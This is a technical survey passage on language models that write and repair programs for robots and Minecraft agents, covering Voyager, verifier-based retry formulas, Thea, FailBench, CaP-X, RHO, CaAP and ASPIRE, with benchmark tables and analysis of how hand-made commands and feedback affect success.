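| Time for all five tasks | not finished | 264 minutes | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Much of the model's code worked the first time. It used an outdated algorithm to detect the ball, which probably explains why one of the three detection trials took much longer than the others, but it still found the ball.

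Opus 4.7 failed to fetch the ball. Its program moved the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but with too little control to bring it back. Neither team had written a program that could do this either. People could do it with a handheld controller and some practice, by watching where the ball rolled and correcting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that worked.

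The dog's own software moved its legs, and the human teams were beginners. The results show how fast a model can now write this kind of program, but not whether a program is the best way to control the dog, because nobody tested a model that steered it command by command.

### Wrong assumptions and wrong measurements

*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a program carries out a mistaken goal or assumption just as it would a correct one. In the first Project Fetch, the team with Claude told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, though the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the dog and switched it off. The same team trained its detector to look for green balls, which worked until the ball lay on green artificial grass.

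Errors in perception cause many of the failures, because every later calculation depends on what the robot perceives. *Code as Policies* attributes many of its real-robot failures to inaccurate object detection, and reports that its detector found blocks more reliably when they were called "squares". In *ProgPrompt*, one real-robot failure happened because the model mistook a soup can for a bottle.

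In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, models had to write the software for a drone that finds and follows a person in an office. In its best runs, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the reference software on four of the five sub-tasks, but not on building a map from video. On the real drone, errors in the map caused errors in locating the drone and planning its route, and the drone flew at a wall that the software had marked as a doorway.

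### Contact

*Beyond NL2Code* (2026) notes that code consists of discrete symbols, whereas physical movement is continuous, uncertain, and dependent on contact and calibration. When a hand folds cloth or screws something in, much of the relevant information is in forces that the program may not measure. According to Li and colleagues, a Google model that wrote code for a real two-armed robot never managed to fold a dress.

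This weakness has shrunk quickly. ASPIRE, a system in which coding agents write and repair robot programs, completed a simulated nut-assembly task in 9% of attempts with Claude Opus 4.6. With the same robot functions and test conditions, Opus 5 reached 98% and Opus 5.5 reached 100%. Force sensing also helps. In FORCA, programs that Claude Fable 5 wrote for a real arm opened a drawer in 10 of 10 trials and turned a door handle in 10 of 10. Without force readings, they opened the drawer in 4 trials and turned the handle in 1.

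### Situations the program doesn't cover

A program reacts only to what its author anticipated. The program for the plate checks its grip just after lifting. If the plate slips on the way to the stove, the arm still moves to the stove, opens an empty gripper, and finishes without reporting an error. Singh and colleagues saw similar gaps, such as a program that finds an object in a cabinet but has no step for opening the cabinet. Differences between simulation and reality cause the same problem. Li and colleagues describe a coding agent that developed a program in simulation for plugging in a charger. On the real arm, the program failed in every trial because the arm couldn't grasp the plug.

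New instructions are a smaller problem than new events, because the model can write another program for them. Even so, Codex struggled with commands much longer or more complex than the examples in its prompt. It could not follow "Build a house with the blocks" because none of the examples showed how to build a three-dimensional structure.

An experiment called URAI, also in Li and colleagues' survey, tested how deciding everything in advance affects an agent's success rate. All the agents had the same tools and differed only in when the model made its decisions. A program written before the task began succeeded in 24% of attempts, while two agents that decided what to do after each tool call succeeded in 60% and 52%.

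## Running the program, checking the result and trying again

A program that fails in a situation its author didn't foresee can go back to the model for repair, as in the pipeline for the plate. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built such a pipeline around GPT-4 for Minecraft, a game in which the player explores a world made of blocks, gathers materials and crafts tools. The game sets no goal, but a player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron, and an iron one to mine diamonds.

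The harness gives the agent, called Voyager, a text list of the player's belongings, position, health and hunger, as well as nearby creatures and the kinds of block within 32 blocks. It includes no images because the version of GPT-4 available at the time accepted only text.

### Voyager's pipeline

Ordinary code fixes the order of events. In condensed form it looks like this:

```python
while True:
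    task = propose_task(state, done, failed)
    program = messages = errors = critique = None
    for attempt in range(4):
        helpers = search_library(task, messages)     # five stored programs
        program = write_program(task, program, messages, errors,
                                critique, helpers)
        state, messages, errors = run(program)
        success, critique = check(task, state)
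        if success:
            break
    if success:
        library.add(program)
        done.append(task)
    else:
        failed.append(task)
```

Three of these functions, `propose_task`, `write_program` and `check`, are separate calls to GPT-4, each with its own prompt. The prompt for proposing a task contains the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible, the player's state, and the tasks completed and failed so far. GPT-4 reasons about the player's progress and then names one task, such as obtaining a wood log. The early prompts are short because the harness adds details like health and time of day only after the agent has completed 15 tasks.

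Voyager's prompt for choosing tasks requires GPT-4 to avoid any that can't be verified from the player's status, such as placing torches, digging holes and building. This simplifies the rest of the pipeline, because the verifier can judge most of the chosen tasks from a list of items. When Wang and colleagues wanted Voyager to build a house, people had to look at the result and write the critique.

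Before GPT-4 writes any code, the cheaper GPT-3.5 drafts general advice on the task. The harness searches the skill library using this advice and any messages from the game, and fetches the five programs whose descriptions match best. In 309 test searches, the right program was among those five 96.5% of the time. GPT-4's prompt for writing code contains these programs, the ready-made commands, and the last program with all the feedback on it. GPT-4 has to explain why the last program failed and plan the steps before it writes a new one.

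The harness then runs the program and collects three kinds of feedback. The ready-made commands write messages to the game's chat, for instance that an iron chestplate needs seven more iron ingots. The code interpreter reports errors that stopped the program and the lines where they occurred. The verifier gets the task and the player's state after the run, and returns its reasoning, a true-or-false verdict, and advice if the task failed.

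If the verdict is true, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program and the harness stores both in the library. If four rounds fail, the harness adds the task to the list of failures, and GPT-4 can propose it again later.

### Making a stone shovel

Wang and colleagues show part of the repair of a program that makes a stone shovel. The recipe needs a cobblestone and two sticks. Sticks are made from planks, and planks are made from logs.

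The first program tried to craft a shovel with too little wood. The chat messages showed that the player needed two more planks to make sticks, and two more sticks to make the shovel. The harness put these messages into the next prompt with the old program, and GPT-4 added checks so that the player would have planks first. The new program counts the sticks. If there are too few, it counts the planks, and if there are too few of those, it mines an acacia log and turns it into planks. Then it makes the sticks and the shovel.

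The verifier only has to find a stone shovel in the inventory. In one example in its prompt, the player was supposed to craft a wooden pickaxe and has a crafting table, six planks and four sticks, but no pickaxe. The correct response is to mark the task as failed and suggest crafting the pickaxe from three planks and two sticks.

The repaired shovel program is more general than the first one because it works whether the player starts with sticks, planks or neither. This makes it worth storing, and a later program can call it as a single command.

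Error messages catch other mistakes. In another example, GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft. The interpreter stopped at that line, and the next version crafted a wooden axe.

The verifier can also be wrong. It sometimes failed to recognise string as a sign that the player had beaten a spider. In one example in its prompt, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the player has killed a zombie, although the flesh could have come from an earlier fight.

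### Results from three runs

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with their own versions of ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, a popular agent that splits a goal into subgoals and works through them in a ReAct-style loop. They ran each method three times for 160 rounds, where a round is one request to the model for a program. The tool columns give the average number of rounds before the agent first made that kind of tool.

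| Method | Different items in each run | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 4, 4, 2 | never | never | never | never |
| Reflexion | 5, 5, 5 | never | never | never | never |
| AutoGPT | 11, 22, 25 | 92 ± 72 | 94 ± 72 | 135 ± 103 | never |
| Voyager | 63, 58, 67 | 6 ± 2 | 11 ± 2 | 21 ± 7 | 102 (one run of three) |

Voyager found 63 different items on average, 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) give a ratio of 3.1 in the journal version of *Voyager*. Three runs is a small sample, but Voyager's worst run found more than twice as many items as AutoGPT's best, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

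The speed figures are less reliable. Wang and colleagues report that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times as fast as AutoGPT, but AutoGPT's average of 92 rounds has a spread of 72, so its runs must have differed greatly. AutoGPT's figure for iron tools can't be right as labelled. If three runs all finish within the 160-round limit and average 135, their standard deviation can't exceed about 43, yet the table gives 103. One run may have continued past the limit, which would also explain why the list of items from AutoGPT's first run contains no tools, although the table counts three successes out of three.

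A further test placed the agents in a new world with an empty inventory and asked for a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Each agent had three attempts per item and 50 rounds per attempt. Voyager, using the library from its earlier runs, succeeded in all 12 attempts and took 18 to 21 rounds on average, depending on the item. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 and took 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts by itself but succeeded in 4 of 12 with Voyager's library.

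### Removing one part at a time

Wang and colleagues also ran Voyager with single parts removed or replaced. The number of items found fell most, by 93% to about four, when code picked each task at random from 101 items that Voyager had previously obtained. In a random order, the player may have to make a diamond sword before it has a pickaxe. The result shows that tasks must come in a workable order, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 has to choose the order. A hand-written list of ten tasks leading to a diamond also did worse than GPT-4's proposals, but a list that short isn't designed to find many different items.

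Removing the verifier cut the number of items by 73%, to about 17, the largest loss from removing any kind of feedback. Part of this loss comes from wasted rounds. Without a verdict, the harness has no signal to stop, so this version always spent four rounds on a task, writing one program in each, even if the first program worked. At that rate, 160 rounds cover only 40 tasks.

The skill library mattered less for early tools than for later ones. Without it, Voyager reached wooden tools after 7 rounds instead of 6, stone tools after 9 instead of 11, and iron tools after 29 instead of 21. No run without the library reached diamond tools, and the number of new items levelled off in the later rounds. This fits the idea that stored programs mainly help with long tasks, which build on many shorter ones.

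Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did, even though GPT-4 proposed the tasks and checked the results in both cases. A newer version of GPT-4 performed about as well as the original, whereas SPRING's fixed questions lost much of their benefit when the model changed.

### Every competitor wrote programs too

It would be easy to read these results as proof that an external pipeline beats step-by-step reasoning, or that programs beat single actions. The appendix of the paper rules out both readings, because it shows what the competitors did:

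| | ReAct | Reflexion | AutoGPT | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes programs | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Messages from the game | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Error messages | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Verifier | no | yes | no | yes |
| Splits the work into tasks | no | no | yes, into subgoals | yes, one new task at a time |
| Skill library | no | no | no | yes |

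The original ReAct agent alternates thoughts with single actions, but this version writes a whole program, revises it three times, and starts again. Wang and colleagues had to adapt these methods because none had been designed for Minecraft. Voyager uses chain-of-thought prompting in all three GPT-4 calls. The experiment therefore compares several agents that all reason step by step and write programs instead of choosing one named action at a time.

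According to this table, Reflexion lacks only two of Voyager's parts, the task proposals and the library. Since removing the library barely slowed Voyager at first, the task proposals probably account for most of the gap between Reflexion's 5 items and Voyager's 63. Reflexion's single task was to explore the world and get as many items as possible. A verifier is of little use there, because no inventory would complete the task. Voyager with random tasks also had a verifier, but found about as few items as Reflexion.

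The clearest evidence that the verifier helps comes from the four crafting tasks in the new world, where GPT-4 split each task into subgoals for both Voyager and AutoGPT. With its library removed, Voyager differed from AutoGPT mainly in having a verifier. It succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts, while AutoGPT succeeded in none.

AutoGPT counted a subgoal as complete if the program raised no error. But Wang and colleagues had designed the ready-made commands to report problems in the chat and let the program continue. A program could therefore fail to make any sticks, and the subgoal would still count as complete. This may explain much of AutoGPT's trouble, though the sample is small and the prompts may differ in other ways.

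All the agents also depended on Mineflayer, a programming interface for Minecraft. One call to `mineBlock` finds blocks of a given kind, walks to them, digs them out and collects them. Wang and colleagues left out agents that play from screen images with a keyboard and mouse, because the comparison would have been unfair. Their results do not measure perception or fine movement. Mistakes also did little lasting harm, because a player who died came back to life nearby with the same belongings.

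### How checking pays off

Long tasks are hard because small failure rates multiply. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, a different team from Voyager's, worked out how much a verifier can help. Suppose a task has $n$ steps and each succeeds with probability $p$. An agent in open loop completes the task only if every step succeeds:

$$P_{\text{open}} = p^n$$

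By one estimate, today's best robot policies succeed on roughly 80 to 90% of steps. At 85% per step, an agent completes a ten-step task only about 20% of the time.

Now let the agent try each step up to $k$ times, with a verifier that judges each try correctly with probability $a$. Each try has four possible outcomes:

| | Verdict: success | Verdict: failure |
|---|---|---|
| The step worked | $pa$: the agent rightly moves on | $p(1-a)$: the agent repeats a step that worked |
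| The step failed | $(1-p)(1-a)$: the agent moves on with a false belief | $(1-p)a$: the agent rightly tries again |

The agent tries again whenever the verdict is failure, which happens with probability

$$r = p(1-a) + (1-p)a$$

To succeed on try $j$, the agent needs $j-1$ verdicts of failure followed by a try that works and that the verifier accepts. That has probability $r^{\,j-1}pa$. Adding up the tries from 1 to $k$ gives the success rate of a step:

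$$p^* = pa\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}$$

The whole task succeeds with probability $(p^*)^n$. For $p = 0.85$, $a = 0.9$ and $k = 3$, the retry rate is $r = 0.085 + 0.135 = 0.22$. The step's success rate is then $p^* = 0.765 \times 0.989 / 0.78 \approx 0.97$, and ten such steps all succeed about 74% of the time.

The benefit depends heavily on the verifier's accuracy. These are the results for $p = 0.85$ and up to three tries per step:

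| Verifier's accuracy | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier, one try | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.97 |

At an accuracy of 0.5, the verifier's verdict is random, so retries don't help. The formula gives a lower success rate than open loop because it counts a step as failed when the verifier rejects the last try, even if that try worked. If the agent always moved on after its last try, the step's success rate would be exactly 0.85, as in open loop. Under the formula, the verifier has to be right about 64% of the time for three tries to match a single unchecked one.

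Extra tries can't make up for a poor verifier. With a verifier accuracy of 0.9, allowing unlimited tries raises the ten-step success rate only from 0.74 to 0.82, because the agent never retries a failed step that the verifier has accepted.

The formula assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a robot repeating the same movement may keep failing in the same way, which makes retries less successful than the formula predicts. They argue that a good harness finds the cause of a failure and changes the next try, so the formula should underestimate the benefit of retrying. Whether it does depends on the kind of failure. In Du and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra corrected failed grasps far more often than alignment failures.

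The verifier's errors may not be independent either. If the camera angle hides the gap between a plate and a gripper, it will probably hide it on the next try too. The formula also assumes that a failed try leaves the scene as it was. That is nearly true in Voyager's game, but a robot that knocks a cup off the table can't try again.

### Thea

Wang and colleagues built a robot harness, Thea, around this idea. The model decides what to do and issues one command per turn, such as driving to a table or picking up a bottle. Each time the robot handles an object, the harness calls a verifier, and the model can't skip the check.

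The verifier, a separate model called Qwen3.7-Plus, receives the current camera pictures and a short description of how the scene should look if the command worked. It doesn't receive the acting model's reasoning or self-assessment, because models are unreliable at judging their own work. The verifier returns a verdict, the evidence for it, and a reason for any failure. After one failed grasp, it reported that the bottle was still on the table, that the gripper had closed without lifting it, and that the robot had stopped too far away. The acting model then decides how to respond, for example by driving closer before trying again.

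Some robot policies don't signal when they have finished. For these, the verifier checks at intervals during the movement and can return a third verdict, that the action is still in progress.

Wang and colleagues tested Thea on a wheeled robot with two arms, at three levels of difficulty: putting one object in a basket, putting all the objects on a table into a basket, and fetching an object from one table and delivering it to another. Each method had 20 trials on the first two levels and 15 on the third, and people judged the outcomes from recordings. Thea was compared with three policies trained on robot data, a planner modelled on SayCan that picks the next action without a verdict on whether the last one succeeded, and an agent modelled on CaP-X that writes and revises programs. The planner and the program-writing agent used the same model (GPT-5.5) and the same robot commands as Thea.

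Thea had the highest success rate at every difficulty level. Its lead was small with one object and grew with the difficulty, as the formula predicts when failures add up over more steps. The trained policies didn't detect failures in the middle of a task, so they never recovered from them.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the verifier's effect, because no run removed only that component. Thea also keeps a running map of objects and their positions, remembers lessons from earlier tasks, and can choose a different command after every step. The program-writing agent had feedback too, through reports on what had changed in the scene and whether the task was complete. The growing lead is therefore consistent with the formula but doesn't confirm it.

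Wang and colleagues measured the verifier's accuracy on 90 moments from recordings of three different robots: 30 successes, 30 failures and 30 actions still in progress. Two people labelled each moment, and the verifier matched their labels 93.3% of the time. It classified all the successes correctly, but it also classified 2 failures and 4 unfinished actions as successes. These errors are harmful because the robot either misses a retry it needs or stops too early.

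For an accuracy of 0.93, a success rate of 0.8 per step and up to five tries, the formula predicts that Thea will complete a five-step task 91% of the time, against 33% in open loop. This prediction depends on all the assumptions about independence, and the accuracy is only a rough estimate because it comes from just 30 moments of each kind.

### Verifiers that work from pictures

Voyager's verifier usually has little to interpret because a Minecraft inventory is an exact list, but a robot's verifier has to work out from pictures whether a peg is all the way in its hole. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell if a robot's attempt had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It scored them by *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.5.

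The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average accuracy of 0.77. At that accuracy, the formula gives the ten-step task above a 44% chance of success, compared with 74% for a verifier with an accuracy of 0.9. The test did not include the strongest models of autumn 2026, so newer verifiers may do better.

The models were good at judging success when it meant that an object had moved to the right place, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on one set. They did little better than guessing when success depended on contact between small parts, and no model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks. Direct control also struggles most with these tight-fitting tasks, so verifiers are least reliable on the tasks where robots most need them.

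Models also tended to report success when the evidence was ambiguous, as Thea's verifier did. More reasoning didn't fix this, and wrong verdicts tended to come with longer reasoning. Cropping the video to the area that decided the outcome raised the best model's score by about two points. A majority vote among the three best models gained about as much, at roughly three times the cost. None of the models used force or sound data, although four of the sources had recorded one or the other.

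Training a model to judge robots' attempts helps mostly with familiar robots. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model on more than 52,000 recorded attempts. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on new attempts by a robot model seen in training. On attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it ranked successes above failures no better than the same model without this training. Navasardyan and colleagues similarly found that every specialised failure detector they could compare with its original model did worse than that model.

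Verifiers can also wrongly report failure. *PLanAR* (2026) describes a sorting task on a real robot in which GPT-5.2 and Qwen-VL-Max almost never succeeded, mainly because they misjudged the state of the scene after an action. For example, a model might report that the gripper was empty after a successful pick. *PLanAR* estimates that if a trial requires six correct judgements, the chance of completing it is 53% at 90% accuracy and about 1.5% at 50% accuracy. This calculation is harsher than Thea's formula because it assumes that any wrong verdict makes the trial fail, whereas in the formula a false report of failure may only lead to an extra try.

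*Guardian* (2025) tested verifiers inside a retry loop on a real robot that put food away, arranged fruit and stacked cups. When a verifier reported a failure, the harness passed its reasoning to the planner and allowed up to three retries. The average success rate was 45% without a verifier and 54% with one trained on robot failures. The same kind of model without that training distinguished successes from failures so poorly that it disrupted attempts that were going well.

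*Guardian* also allows a rough check of the formula. Navasardyan and colleagues measured the trained verifier's balanced accuracy at 0.74 on recordings of the same robot policy. If each task is treated as a single step with a success rate of 0.45 per try and up to four tries, the formula predicts about 65% success, but the robot reached 54%. The comparison is crude because the verifier also judges plans and each task has several steps, but such a shortfall would be expected if the robot often repeated its mistakes.

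## How much the hand-made commands contribute

Voyager's programs can be short because commands like `mineBlock` do so much. If an agent with such commands beats one that reasons freely and chooses its own movements, part of its advantage comes from the hand-written commands. Measuring that part requires varying the commands while keeping the models and tasks the same, as Fu and colleagues did in *CaP-X*.

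### One command and its parts

To lift a red cube, a program has to know where to put the robot's fingers. With high-level commands, this takes one line:

```python
grip, turn = sample_grasp_pose("red cube")
```

With low-level commands, the same job looks roughly like this:

```python
cam = get_observation()["robot0_robotview"]
depth = cam["images"]["depth"][:, :, 0]
found = segment_sam3_text_prompt(cam["images"]["rgb"], "red cube")
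mask = max(found, key=lambda f: f["score"])["mask"]
grips, scores = plan_grasp(depth, cam["intrinsics"], mask.astype(np.int32))
best = cam["pose_mat"] @ grips[scores.argmax()]    # from camera to room
grip, turn = best[:3, 3], to_quaternion(best[:3, :3])
```

The program finds the pixels that show the cube, gets a list of possible grips, and picks the one with the highest score. The grip planner gives positions relative to the camera, so the program must convert them into positions in the room. If the model omits this conversion, the arm reaches for the wrong place. The model also has to write `to_quaternion`, which converts the hand's rotation to the format the arm's software expects.

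Even the low-level commands rely heavily on software other people built. Neural networks find the cube and propose grips, and a solver computes the joint angles. Two later benchmarks give agents less help. *CodeActionBench* (2026) withholds the outputs of specialist perception models, and in *LIBERO-Agent* (2026) the agents send short sequences of the simulator's own actions.

### Eight settings

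Fu and colleagues used seven simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking one cube on another, re-stacking cubes, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and passing an object from one arm to the other. Twelve models wrote the programs. The strongest were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each task had 100 trials per setting.

| Setting | Commands | How the program perceives the scene | Attempts and feedback |
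|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact positions from the simulator | One program |
| S2 | High-level | Cameras | One program |
| S3 | Low-level, with usage examples | Cameras | One program |
| S4 | Low-level, without examples | Cameras | One program |
| M1 | High-level | Cameras | Several programs, with printed output and error messages |
| M2 | High-level | Cameras | As M1, plus the current camera picture |
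| M3 | High-level | Cameras | As M1, plus a text description of what changed |
| M4 | Low-level, with usage examples | Cameras | As M3 |

Reporting results by setting matters because, as Li and colleagues point out, a reader can't interpret a success rate from the benchmark's name alone.

### What the commands add in a single attempt

Average success across the models rose at every step from S4 to S1. Only the step from S3 to S2 replaces low-level commands with high-level ones. The step from S4 to S3 adds examples to the documentation, and the step from S2 to S1 removes perception errors. Some low-level programs failed because the code didn't run, but Fu and colleagues found that this explains only part of the difference. According to the CaP-X project page, *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*, high-level commands helped weaker models most.

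Seven CaP-X authors, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote programs using the same commands as the models. Their programs succeeded in 88.5% of single-turn attempts on average. The best models averaged just over 30%, 56 percentage points lower.

The people, however, could run their programs, read the output and fix the mistakes. They spent a few hours each on lifting and stacking cubes, and two to three weeks each on peg insertion and the two-arm handover. The models had to write a program once, without running it. The 88.5% therefore shows what a programmer can achieve with these commands, and the gap reflects the models not being able to test their programs as well as any lack of skill.

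High-level commands also limit what a program can do. A program that relies on `sample_grasp_pose` has to use whatever grip the command returns. With low-level commands, models found their own solutions. One program for a table-top task rejected high-scoring grips from the side and chose one from above, which is more reliable there. Another, for wiping up a spill, asked a vision model to point at the "brown spill" and, if that failed, searched for a "stain" and then for "brown liquid". On a real robot, a program calculated the direction of a wall from depth measurements so the robot could press a lift button straight on. A designer would have had to anticipate each of these needs to build them into a command. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend judging general-purpose agents mainly on low-level commands.

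### Feedback in place of commands

Most models did better when they could see a program's printed output and error messages and then write another program (M1). They often added print statements to show the program's estimate of an object's position, and used the output to find mistakes. Adding the current camera picture made results worse than text alone (M2). Results were best when a second model described in words what had changed (M3).

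Fu and colleagues suspect that models have had little training in combining code with pictures of physical work. But M2 and M3 differ in more than the form of the feedback, because the second model in M3 also judges whether the task is complete. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may not have the same difficulty, since GPT-6 Astra can control a robot arm directly from camera pictures.

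Fu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with low-level commands and the same text feedback (M4). It did much better than it had with high-level commands and a single attempt, and could match its results with high-level commands and feedback. Repeated attempts made up for the missing high-level commands but took time. When Gemini 3 Pro stacked cubes, a trial took 28 seconds on average with one low-level program and 114 seconds with high-level commands and text feedback.

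### CaP-Agent0

Fu and colleagues then combined low-level commands with three aids in an agent called CaP-Agent0. The first is the text description of what changed.

The second is a skill library. The agent's developers collected successful programs from all twelve models and had Gemini 3 Pro pick out recurring functions. Most of the nine functions it chose do geometry, such as converting a depth image into 3D points, and one selects grips from above. Unlike Voyager's library, which stores programs for whole tasks, this one stores small tools. Models wrote these functions, but the programs they were taken from came from the same seven tasks that Fu and colleagues used for the main test.

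The third aid is parallel drafting. In each round, a model merges nine drafts, either all from one model or three each from three models. In one case, a single draft for re-stacking cubes had no plan for a bad grip. After the grip failed, the model added a check for that one failure. Merged programs tended to include such fallbacks from the start, and trials with them needed fewer rounds on average.

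In tests with Gemini 3 Pro as the base model, the three aids together raised the success rate well above that of a single low-level program. With drafts from three models, CaP-Agent0 averaged 68.3% over the seven tasks and did about as well as or better than the human-written programs on four of them. It never inserted the peg, and it completed the handover in only 20 of 100 trials. Adding a prompt that told the model to distrust its output and look for evidence of success lowered the average slightly, to 65.4%.

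*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) reports a 24% success rate for CaP-Agent0 when it is limited to one program and has no usage examples. That is a little below the project page's figure for the best models in a single attempt, and both figures are less than half of 68.3%.

When a pipeline uses hand-made commands such as `sample_grasp_pose`, some of its success comes from the designer who wrote them, which complicates the claim that an external pipeline beats free reasoning. Feedback and repeated attempts can partly make up for the lack of such commands. That improvement does come from the external structure, because code decides when to run the program, what to report and when to ask for another. CaP-X doesn't measure how this contribution compares with free reasoning, because every agent in it writes programs.

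### Against policies trained on robot data

Fu and colleagues also compared CaP-Agent0 with vision-language-action models (VLAs) on 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that changes the tasks slightly. One kind of change swaps the starting positions of objects, and the other changes the instruction, for example from putting a moka pot on the stove to putting a frying pan there. Each task had 50 trials with each kind of change. The strongest VLA in the comparison was π0.5. The table gives the percentage of trials that succeeded.

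| Task set | Change | π0.5 | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Positions | 17 | 22 |
| Objects | Instruction | 1 | 18 |
| Goals | Positions | 38 | 26 |
| Goals | Instruction | 2 | 17 |
| Spatial | Positions | 20 | 12 |
| Spatial | Instruction | 1 | 14 |

CaP-Agent0 clearly outperformed π0.5 when the instruction changed. When positions changed, CaP-Agent0 did better on one set and π0.5 on two. Overall, CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 18% of trials and π0.5 in 13%, so neither was reliable. Two other VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, averaged 0% success on every set.

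The two systems fail differently, which the averages don't show. With changed positions, π0.5 succeeded in at least 88% of trials on seven tasks and never succeeded on 18. This would fit a policy that repeats learned movements, which work only if the important objects are still within reach of them. CaP-Agent0 did not exceed 66% on any task, but it failed completely on only three.

Ready-made commands can hold an agent back as well as help it, and many of CaP-Agent0's failures began with them. The image model often picked out the tomato sauce can when asked for the alphabet soup can. The camera's angle led the planner to propose slanted grips, and the arm often knocked over other objects on the way because the motion commands didn't avoid collisions.

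Controlling a wheeled robot in a simulated house, CaP-Agent0 picked up a radio in 56% of 25 trials, compared with 36% for a human-written program. Both picked up a soda can in 72% of trials. When the robot came too close to the radio to see it properly, CaP-Agent0 could move back for a better view. *MobiAgent* (2026) describes a later test of these two tasks, in which CaP-X navigated reliably but often failed to grasp the object.

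Programs remain brittle at movements such as inserting and pouring, so Fu and colleagues suggest that a program could handle the logic and recovery and call a VLA for those movements.

### Training a small model to use the commands

Training a model to use the commands can also improve its performance. In CaP-RL, Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model with public weights, on three of the tasks. The model wrote programs, the simulator ran them, and the reward depended on the result. Training used high-level commands and exact object positions so that camera errors wouldn't make a correct program fail and lose its reward. The tests used cameras. The table gives success rates from 100 trials per task in simulation and 25 on a real arm.

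| Test | Before training | After training | Human-written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulation | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack cubes, simulation | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wipe up a spill, simulation | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lift a cube, real arm | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack cubes, real arm | 12% | 76% | 84% |

Before training, the model's program for stacking cubes moved the open gripper over the green cube without picking up the red one. Afterwards it gripped the red cube first and calculated the height from the sizes of both cubes, instead of adding a fixed five centimetres. The skill carried over to the real arm because the program called the same commands there. The results show that a small model can learn to use good commands, but they don't show that it can work without them.

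### Later results

RHO, a method from Elmaaroufi and colleagues, does its trial and error before the test. A coding agent repeatedly edits a folder of program files, runs them in the simulator, and keeps each version that does best on at least one test case. The finished program uses low-level commands and needs no further calls to a code-writing model. The table compares RHO with CaP-Agent0 on the seven tasks, with 100 trials each.

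| Task | CaP-Agent0 | RHO |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 97% | 98% |
| Stack cubes | 98% | 98% |
| Re-stack cubes | 89% | 54% |
| Wipe up a spill | 100% | 100% |
| Insert the peg | 0% | 1% |
| Lift with two arms | 74% | 53% |
| Hand over between arms | 20% | 86% |
| Average | 68.3% | 70.0% |

The averages are almost equal, but RHO's search took 200 rounds, cost about $2,800, and used ten of each task's 100 test cases. Without the search, a single session with a coding agent produced programs that succeeded in only 13% to 30% of trials.

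Too much imposed structure hurt performance. Qwen3.6-27B reached 18% when Elmaaroufi and colleagues required it to write its program as a finite state machine (a fixed scheme of states and transitions), and 35% when it could choose the form itself.

*CaAP* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much feedback adds when the model and the commands stay the same. The system lets a program stop itself and return control to the model when something looks wrong, and choose which movements to record for a second model to describe. On 30 LIBERO-PRO tasks with ten trials each, a program written once and reused succeeded in 11% of trials. Letting the model write new code after each round raised success to 29%. Adding self-stopping and recording raised it to 55%, and adding lessons and tools saved from earlier practice raised it to 61%.

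CaP-Agent0 scored 44.6% when they also reran it on the seven tasks with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Their own system scored 65.7% with the same model and one draft per round instead of nine. CaP-Agent0's score therefore depends heavily on the models that write its drafts, though this test had only 25 trials per task.

The results on LIBERO-PRO have risen quickly. These are averages over 60 test sets, which pair each of the 30 tasks with each kind of change:

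| System | Practice before the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (VLA) | Training on recordings of the original LIBERO tasks | 13% |
| CaP-Agent0 | None | 18% |
| Continuous Reasoning (VLA) | Training on recordings of the original LIBERO tasks | 44% |
| RHO | Search on the original LIBERO tasks | 45% |
| CaAP | None | 54% |
| CaAP | 34 trial runs per task | 73% |
| ASPIRE with Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 trial runs per task | 62% |
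| ASPIRE with Claude Opus 5.5 | 176 trial runs per task | 99% |

VLAs have improved too, and the best one in the table is now about ten points behind CaAP without practice. CaAP's 54% counts every trial that reached the goal at any point. Its lead is smaller if only trials that were still successful at the end count, which lowers its score to 50%.

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) let a coding agent debug its programs using a detailed record of what each command received and returned, and save the repairs in a skill library. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 15% without this practice and 62% with it. Replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5, with the same commands and test, raised the score to 99%. Practice and better models could therefore close most of the gap that hand-made commands had filled in early 2026.

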